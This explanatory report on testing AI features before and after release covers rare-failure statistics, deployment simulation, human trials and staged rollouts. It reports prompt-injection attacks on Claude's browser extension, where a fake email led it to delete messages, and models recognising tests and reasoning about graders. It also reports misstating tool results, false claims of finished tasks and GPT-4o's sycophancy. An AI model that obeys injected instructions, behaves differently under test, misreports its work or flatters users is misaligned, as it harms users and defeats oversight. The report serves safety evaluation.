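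It is not yet clear how well the grids work in practice. Saxena and colleagues demonstrated them on systems whose outcomes they already knew, which is easier than judging a new proposal. The grids also leave out deliberate misuse and unintended privacy violations, so they would not identify the case of the teenager asking about a fatal dose. But they take little time to use, and a team using them has to state what accuracy it needs before it has a prototype to defend.

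### What a clean test proves

If the company goes ahead with the original idea anyway, it needs to know how often the assistant will give a dangerous answer, and guesses are unreliable. In the antibiotic study, the hospital teams expected most of their failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year.

So testers put 5,000 questions to the assistant, and pharmacists check every answer and find none that is dangerous. Let *p* be the true share of dangerous answers and *n* the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

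(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 5,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. At 200,000 questions a day, that allows up to 120 dangerous answers a day, though the real number could be zero. To show that there would be fewer than one a day, the company would need a bound of 1 in 200,000, which takes about 600,000 clean tests. If a pharmacist spent two minutes checking each answer, the work would take 20,000 hours, or more than ten years full-time. A single dangerous answer among the original 5,000 would raise the bound to about 190 a day.

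The company can get more from its tests by concentrating on the questions where a mistake could do the most harm. Suppose 1% of questions, or 2,000 a day, concern babies or medicines whose harmful dose is close to the helpful one. If about 6,000 tests on these questions produced no dangerous answers, that would indicate fewer than one dangerous answer a day among them. The other 198,000 questions still need their own limit on dangerous answers, but the company may accept a looser one if mistakes there are mostly mild.

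These figures assume that the tests resemble real use. Questions written by pharmacists will probably have correctly spelled drug names and all the necessary details, while a tired parent may type "how much calpol 2yr old hot". If real questions are harder than the tests, the true rate can be above the bound. An existing service can reduce this problem with deployment simulation, which replays past conversations through the new model. The tests must also be independent, because 5,000 rewordings of 50 questions provide much less evidence than 5,000 separate questions. If the team fixes the failures it finds and runs the same questions again, a clean result mostly shows that it fixed those failures. The team needs a new set of questions for the rule of three to apply.

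### When the grader makes mistakes

Paying pharmacists to read 600,000 answers would cost too much, so a company will probably use another model as a grader to label each answer as dangerous or acceptable. Suppose that 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the grader catches 95% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones.

| Out of 1,000,000 answers | Number | Flagged by the grader |
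|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are real, or about 1 in 106. False alarms far outnumber the real cases, as in testing for a rare disease. In live use, the pharmacy would get about 2,000 flags a day, about 19 of them real. At two minutes each, checking them would take 67 hours every day. For half of the flags to be real, the grader would have to flag only about one safe answer in 10,500.

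The same problem distorts estimates of how often the assistant fails. A team that counted flags would report a failure rate of 1%, a hundred times the true figure. It could subtract the expected false alarms, but the result would be accurate only if the team knew the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the team believed the grader wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe answers rather than 1%, its corrected estimate would still be more than ten times too high.

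A second grading model with the same accuracy could recheck the flagged answers. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, nearly half of the answers still flagged would be dangerous, but the two models together would miss about 10% of the dangerous answers instead of 5%. In practice, two models may well misjudge the same answers, so the gain would be smaller. The company still needs pharmacists to check a random sample of the flagged answers to find out how many are dangerous. They should also check some of the unflagged answers, because that is the only way to find out what the grader misses.

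### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Counting failures discards some information. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that got a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used these small probabilities to predict failures that had not yet occurred in testing.

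The researchers first estimated, for each test question, the probability that the model would give a harmful answer. They could ask the question hundreds of times, which takes a lot of computation, or calculate the model's probability of producing one particular harmful text, which takes little but ignores other wordings. They then took the ten questions with the highest probabilities. In many cases, these top probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one question in *n* exceeds, then −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by about the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold. Plotting −ln *Q*(*n*) against *n* with logarithmic scales on both axes gives a straight line, which the researchers extended to numbers of questions they had not tested.

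Here is how this might look for the pharmacy, with invented numbers. The company tests 1,000 questions and forecasts the rest.

| One question in every | Chance of a dangerous answer is at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

From 100 to 1,000 questions, the probability rises from 10^−6 to 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives about 10^−2.7 for 10,000 questions, and once more gives about 10^−1.8 for 100,000. The company would probably have seen no dangerous answers in its test, but it could now expect 100,000 questions to include one that the assistant answers dangerously about once in every 60 attempts.

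Small chances also add up across questions. If 10,000 customers each ask a question with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one customer will get such an answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

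This improves on counting failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a company deciding whether to launch, and about a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk. The researchers extrapolated at most a thousandfold, so with 1,000 test questions and 200,000 real ones a day, the pharmacy would pass the tested range after five days. Another model wrote the queries. The method also assumes that the kind of question stays the same, which becomes less likely as customers find new uses for the assistant. Finally, it needs a way to recognise a harmful answer. In the chemical tests a keyword such as "bleach" was often enough, but the pharmacy's answers are harder to judge because the same dose can be safe for one customer and dangerous for another.

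### Why one score is not enough

In FMEA, teams usually rank failures by scoring each from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, then multiplying the three scores. Shebl and colleagues explain why this is invalid. The scores only put failures in order, and an 8 for severity need not be twice as bad as a 4, so their product has no clear meaning. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give the same product, 192, as scores of 8, 3 and 8, but one more point for severity adds 64 to the first product and only 24 to the second.

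For the pharmacy, a mild, frequent problem could get the same score as a rare, fatal one. Even a properly calculated average would not show who would be harmed or whether the harm could be undone. It is more useful to record frequency, severity, reversibility and who is affected separately.

| Hazard | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient to take weekly methotrexate, an arthritis drug, every day | Can be fatal | Only if someone notices in time | The patient, often an older person |
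| Gives a dose for the wrong strength of children's syrup | Possible liver damage | Usually, if treatment starts within hours | A child who has never used the app |
| Fails to send a reminder after a software update | Usually mild, but serious for some conditions | Often, by taking the dose late | People who have come to rely on reminders |
| Sends too many simple questions to a pharmacist | A short delay | Yes | Pharmacists and other customers waiting |

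The reviewers could use the table to decide to allow hundreds of unnecessary referrals a day to prevent one methotrexate mistake. They could also see that the child depends entirely on an adult noticing the error, which is a reason to send those questions to a pharmacist even if the assistant rarely gets them wrong.

An overall failure rate can hide the same kind of difference between groups of customers. Suppose a tenth of the questions come from people who write in a language other than English, and the 5,000 clean tests include 500 of theirs. The upper bound for this group is 3/500, or 0.6%, ten times the bound for all customers. These customers ask 20,000 questions a day, so they could still be getting up to 120 dangerous answers a day. Testing 5,000 of their questions with no failures would lower that to 12.

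## Testing in conditions close to real use

The pharmacy's 5,000 tests produced no dangerous answers, but they support an upper limit on the rate of such answers in real use only if customers ask similar questions. Offline evaluations use fixed test sets, which are easy to reuse and make versions easy to compare, but they can be a poor guide to what happens after launch.

Testers can only write tests for failures they have thought of. They also prefer difficult questions, because easy ones rarely find anything, which distorts the failure rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's own set of challenging prompts. On the prompts about hate, GPT-5.1 gave an unacceptable reply 15.9% of the time. In real ChatGPT conversations, a grader found hateful content in 0.038% of the model's replies, a rate about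 400 times lower. On the extremism prompts, four successive models had perfect scores, but all four sometimes produced extremist content for real users.

Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, warn that a model's training data may have included the test questions, or similar ones, which would inflate its score. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would with a customer.

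### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, tested new models on real users' messages. Their method, deployment simulation, starts with user messages picked at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, the researchers keep the conversation up to that point, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. If a student had spent nine messages on an essay and then asked for a source, the researchers would delete the old model's answer, and the new model could reply with a real source or an invented one.

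Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any they find to their list, fix the grader's instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. If 20 in 100,000 replies contain an invented fact, they forecast the same rate after release. Once the new model is released, they run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the two rates to see how far off the forecast was.

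The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including helping with self-harm and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions could matter to a reviewer, because someone with an embarrassing question may well choose a temporary chat, and someone worried about a medical report will probably attach it.

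OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team could not have adjusted to fit the real rates but which came too late to inform the launch.

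### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One predicted that a new model would do worse than the old one in real use if it did worse on the challenging prompts. The other assumed that every rate would stay the same.

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%), little better than chance. Nine of the 13 cases involved earlier models, for which OpenAI made the forecasts afterwards.

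A reviewer does not know in advance which rates will change that much. The simulation was right in 20 of the 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, and the challenging prompts were right in 16. Small changes seldom affect a decision to launch, so it is fair to concentrate on the large ones, but 20 out of 27 is closer to how often a reviewer could expect the simulation to be right for any one category.

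For GPT-5.4, the results for exact rates were more mixed.

| Replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what the model's reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
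| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts would have been very useful. The last was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for something. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless. The error in the forecast for emotional reliance is more worrying, because the forecast did not indicate that the rate would more than double.

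Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of GPT-5.2, so the simulation's errors often outweighed the information it added. The March forecasts, the only ones available before the launch, were not clearly more accurate than either simple method.

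OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 to find the cause of the errors. The rates should have matched those in real use, but for some behaviours they were far off, so the simulated environment was at fault. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from the live service, and says it has since corrected this. Without such mismatches, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, but the corrected version still has to be tested on a new release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across all the models of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10, the forecast would typically be about 7 or 15.

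The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, the audit found it. But the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer one.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can tell a test from real use. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as real conversations or tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It mislabelled the real conversations mostly because some users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

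The model recognised tests largely from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The standard tests in this comparison covered mathematics, programming, cheating on tasks and scheming against developers, so other safety tests may be harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI notes that it draws many of its usual tests from real traffic, which avoids the problem.

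A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way in it, so the researchers also read the model's written reasoning. In the tests for cheating and scheming, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62% to 76% of transcripts, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Another model judged that such thoughts influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations. Good behaviour in these tests is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will treat a customer.

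The pharmacy could easily adapt this sorting exercise by mixing its test questions with real messages that customers have sent to its pharmacists and asking a model to tell them apart. If the model succeeds almost every time, the test questions need more of the spelling mistakes and missing details found in real messages.

### When a feature can act

Replay is harder when a feature uses tools. Suppose an agent has to cancel a duplicate order in a shop's database. A realistic replay needs the database as it was on the day of the original request, and rebuilding it may be impractical. But if the testers connect an unreleased model to the live database, it could delete real orders and cause the kind of harm they are trying to predict.

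OpenAI used a second model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes the response that the real system would probably have given. To make these responses realistic, OpenAI gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time of the conversation, a collection of past commands and responses, and read-only access to some network services. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 programming tasks from its own staff.

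A third model then saw pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time with all the aids, which is no better than guessing. This is a strong result for programming, though a person might notice differences that the model missed. Most companies will also struggle to copy the method, because the researchers used only tasks for which they had a complete record of the code.

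The simulation can show when a newer model is worse. It predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories of this work. OpenAI says in its safety report on the next model, GPT-5.6, that separate tests found it more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in programming tasks.

### Public conversations as a substitute

A company without its own chat records can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, donated by people in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through three versions of GPT-5. Their forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent traffic. With the WildChat forecasts, they picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

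In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The predictions were surprisingly good for such old data, but the errors for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Outside testers also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, and without it, hidden uncertainty was much harder for the grader to detect.

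The researchers could check these forecasts only against ChatGPT, the product that WildChat's users were talking to. Public chats could help a pharmacy or bank choose between two models, but they are too general to predict how often customers will get the wrong dose or interest rate.

### Rare failures and new functions

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The pharmacy gets 200,000 questions a day, so a failure at that rate would happen about once a day. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could deliberately replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then adjust the rates to account for this. For now, a company that worries about a rare but fatal mistake needs red-teaming and tests aimed at that mistake.

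A more serious limit for a new feature is that past users did not have it. For example, the makers of the photo app want to add a button that restyles any picture, but their records show people cropping photos and adjusting colours. Nobody has asked the app to undress a classmate, because it couldn't. If the makers replayed a million past edits through the new model, they would probably find no problems, but they would learn nothing about the requests the button will attract.

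Even a change in how a product looks or sounds can alter what people say to it. OpenAI's testers thanked ChatGPT more often once it had a human-sounding voice, and a replay of typed messages from before the change would have missed this. A replay also produces only one reply, which the real user never sees, so it can't show how the user would respond. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting how often single replies would break a rule. Their result may not apply to a user's dependence on a chatbot, which develops over weeks as each influences the other.

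Replay is therefore most useful when a company changes the model, instructions or filters behind a feature that people already use, which happens often. It is less reliable when the feature reaches a new group, such as teenagers, and least reliable for a new function. The pharmacy could replay messages customers have sent to its pharmacists, if data protection law allows it. But people may ask a machine questions they would be embarrassed to ask a pharmacist. The pharmacy needs to let some people try the assistant to find out what they would ask and what they would do with the answer.

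### A trial of medical chatbots

The largest such study of medical advice suggests that tests without people can be badly misleading. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five actions ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

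The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use any method they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. In a further test, they replaced the participants with a model that simulated a patient seeking advice from another model.

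| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A model playing the patient, advised by a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People advised by a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better at choosing an action than people who didn't, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a model.

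Scores on medical exam questions would not have predicted this. The researchers also gave the models 236 questions from a standard test on the same conditions, and the models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

The simulated patients were little better as a guide. They did better than real people and behaved far more alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how hard real people found it. A company that used them to decide which parts of its product to fix could easily have fixed the wrong ones.

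### Where the right answers got lost

Given the full scenario, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, but in the transcripts of its conversations with participants, it named one only 65.7% of the time. This was partly because people did not know what to tell it. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

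The second loss came after the models had given their advice, when many participants saw a correct answer but didn't recognise it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct, hardly better than picking at random from the suggestions.

Small differences in wording also affected a model's advice. Two participants sent it very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

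Each problem suggests a different design change. If information is missing, the feature can ask follow-up questions, as Copilot Health does. If users can't choose between several suggestions, the feature could put the most urgent one first and state plainly what to do about it. Using a model that scores better on medical exams would not necessarily help with either problem.

The models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gains will carry over to real users. The participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe symptoms more fully or less clearly. Low pay and low stakes may have made some participants careless, but the group without a model had the same pay and stakes, so this is unlikely to explain why that group was better at naming medical conditions. The exact percentages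 may be out of date, but companies still need to test with people, because a model's score alone doesn't show what customers will leave out or ignore.

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) quotes Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the study, who compares such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines. The comparison is a good argument for a trial before the first launch. But chatbots, unlike medicines, change after their trials, and repeating a full trial for every new model would be impractical. A company could instead repeat a smaller trial after major changes and use replay for minor ones.

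### Field tests at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been developing a more general way to test AI products with people. In its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, each product goes through model testing with prepared prompts, red-teaming, and field testing, in which people use the product for an ordinary task.

Five organisations submitted seven products to the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The testers used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. For example, they asked about a television series without wanting spoilers, to test whether a product could protect private or dangerous information. They also planned meals around dietary restrictions and asked for travel advice. A product failed if it gave out information it should have withheld, or if it withheld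 too much.

After each task, field testers filled in a questionnaire that included a question about how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip. The answers are useful because a bad recipe harms only people who follow it.

NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the products, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Product | Prepared prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
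|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The television product looked safest with prepared prompts and riskiest in ordinary use, while the meal planner showed the opposite pattern. Prepared prompts can evidently make a product look either safer or riskier than it is in ordinary use. But the television task had only three prompts and the meal task eight, so a longer list might have come closer to the field results. The tasks were also harmless, so the pilot is stronger evidence that the method is workable than that it predicts serious harm.

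In 111 of 741 judgments (15%), trained annotators could not tell whether a product had broken its rules. For the meal planner, the annotators' answers about the field tests produced a risk score of 3.56, while the testers' own answers produced 2.03. The two groups answered different questions, but the gap may mean that some users did not notice when the product ignored their diet, which a company would miss if it relied only on testers' satisfaction.

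NIST uses ARIA to give organisations testing methods they can use themselves, not to certify products. In September 2026 it published a manual for planning such tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft NIST released in August, sets out a broader four-stage method for choosing tests that suit an organisation's goals.

### What a trial costs and what it can find

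Participants are a small part of the cost. Bean and colleagues paid each person £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected the data in less than eight weeks. Most of the work was in preparation. Seven doctors prepared the scenarios and answers, and the researchers ran three small pilots to improve the instructions. They also had to replace 98 participants after a technical fault stopped the models from replying. In NIST's programme, specialists from several fields write the scenarios, and people initially do all the annotation by hand.

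A trial of this size can detect common problems but not rare ones. With 600 responses in each group and success rates near 44%, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight percentage points, but it could easily miss a difference of three. Even if none of 600 responses led to a dangerous action, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 0.5% (by the rule of three), or up to 1,000 cases a day at the pharmacy.

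The pharmacy should therefore use a trial to find out whether people understand the assistant, and leave the rarest errors to other tests. It could recruit 600 parents and carers, give each a description of a feverish child and a picture of a medicine bottle, and ask how many millilitres they would measure out. Half would use the assistant that calculates a dose, and half the version that only shows the official leaflet. Checking the doses people chose, rather than the answers they received, would reveal mistakes such as reading the wrong line of the leaflet. Unlike an A/B test on customers, the trial would put no child at risk.

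A trial lasting several weeks, like the four-week study of ChatGPT users, might reveal loneliness or dependence that a one-hour session can't. Trials also miss harm to bystanders unless someone looks for it, for example by asking people who appear in photographs what they think of the edited versions. Participants who know researchers are watching are unlikely to try anything cruel or illegal, so red-teamers have to test for deliberate misuse.

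The people most at risk are the hardest to include in tests. A company can't responsibly recruit someone in a suicidal crisis to see whether its chatbot makes things worse. Bean and colleagues used invented cases partly to protect their participants. A clinician can play a patient in crisis, but will tend to mention the details that matter because they know which ones do, while many people in the Oxford trial did not know what to say.

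## Releasing to a few users first, watching, and withdrawing

Trials leave out people in crisis, so these people first use a new feature after its release. In a staged release, the company gives the feature to a small group, checks what happens, and then decides whether to enlarge the group. This limits how many people a fault can affect before the company finds it.

### Planning the stages

A plan for the pharmacy's assistant might look like this.

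| Who gets it | For how long | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 300 employees | 2 weeks | Any dangerous answer |
| 2,000 adult volunteers, while a pharmacist is on duty | 4 weeks | Any dangerous answer, or reminders that fail to arrive |
| 5% of adult customers, picked at random | 8 weeks | Any serious injury, or more than one dangerous answer in 100,000 |
| 95% of adult customers | 6 months | More overdoses or missed doses than among the other 5% |

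Employees can describe a fault precisely, but few of them will use the assistant while looking after a feverish baby at two in the morning. Volunteers are likely to be more confident with technology than other customers. The pharmacy therefore needs a randomly chosen group to estimate how often the assistant fails. If that group asked 10,000 questions a day for eight weeks, the total would be 560,000, close to the 600,000 tests without a dangerous answer that would show fewer than one such answer a day after full release. But pharmacists could check only a sample of the answers.

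Each stage has to last long enough for a harm to develop and for someone to notice it, and adding users does not shorten that time. A wrong dose can injure a child within days, while dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop. Few companies would delay a launch for half a year, so the plan keeps 5% of customers on the old app. The pharmacy can then compare the two groups even after almost everyone has the assistant.

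AI model releases usually move faster. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026, at the US government's request, and began a wider release about two weeks later. In September, it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A stage of this length may reveal a technical fault or security weakness, but it is too short to reveal emotional dependence.

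The pharmacy should write down its stopping rules before the first stage, because a team about to launch can explain away almost any bad number. Some rules can work automatically. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI had meant to improve the length of replies, but its monitoring software detected an increase in content flags, which are automatic warnings about what conversations contain.

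Someone must also be able to switch the feature off at any hour without asking the manager responsible for the launch. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own staff's use of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitoring software alerts people who can stop the model's work, and that the company restricted internal use at first, then made the model more widely available to employees.

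### A browser extension that began with 1,000 users

In August 2025, Anthropic started a pilot of a browser extension that lets its chatbot, Claude, read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages or emails. In one test before the pilot, Claude read a fake security email containing instructions to delete the user's messages, and deleted them without asking.

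Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. On four separate browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and asked for people whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. It also blocked Claude from some types of website, including financial services. Anthropic wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release but did not announce a threshold.

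The programmer Simon Willison called the lower rate, 11.2%, "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to release such a product without completely reliable protection. He was right about an agent acting alone. But Anthropic ran the tests in an autonomous mode, while the extension's normal settings made Claude ask users before high-risk actions such as purchases. The pilot's users therefore had a protection that the tests left out, provided they read the requests before approving them.

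Anthropic widened the release as its test results improved.

| Date | Who could use the extension | Attacks that succeeded with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with the best model |
| August 2026 | Subscribers to any paid plan | 0% to 0.3% with the newest models |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly to measure progress. In November, Anthropic said that a success rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk". It later retested Opus 4.5, the best model in November, against stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of those attacks succeeded even with the best safeguards available in November. A published rate describes the attacks that testers knew at the time, and real attackers keep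 inventing new ones. Anthropic has since retired its original test because no attack in it succeeds against the newest models.

The number of victims can also grow while the attack success rate falls. Suppose one user in a hundred meets a real attack each month. With 1,000 users and a success rate of 11.2%, about one attack would succeed each month, but with 3 million users and a rate of 1.4%, 420 would. The extension grew to more than 3 million users, according to the security company Koi, which found a flaw that could have let any website control the assistant. Anthropic fixed the flaw after Koi reported it in December 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026). The published attack rates did not reveal it because the weakness was in the extension's code rather than in the model's judgement. *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported another outside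 warning in July 2026, weeks before the full release.

Claude can now act in the browser without asking the user to approve every step. A separate program checks each action against the user's request and blocks those that do not match. Users can go back to approving actions themselves, and employers can limit the extension to approved websites. Anthropic has reduced human checking while enlarging the audience, so the automatic safeguards have much more to catch than in the pilot.

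### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI also tried an update on a small group before releasing it to everyone in April 2025, but misread the results. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's fullest account of the update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. In training, reward signals score a model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which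 had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch. These mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, those who tried the update seemed to like it.

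None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although the company's rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Experienced employees also talked with each new model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI says that some felt the model was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. A *New York Times* investigation by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries (2025), which Khaleej Times republished as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gives a more damaging account. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on the company's messaging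 system to discuss the model's sycophancy. Four employees said that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return to this version each day.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem, but they agree that OpenAI had a warning from experienced staff and favourable numbers from users, and launched because of the numbers. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this the biggest mistake. OpenAI has since called the decision "the wrong call".

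| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday 25 April | Everyone has the update, which the release notes describe as making "subtle changes" |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night changes its written instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
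| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI announces the reversal |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation and a list of promised changes |

The release went from a small test to hundreds of millions of users in about a day. Some of the replies that followed were silly, such as encouragement for a café serving soggy cereal, but others were dangerous. When one user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised the user for "speaking your truth", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

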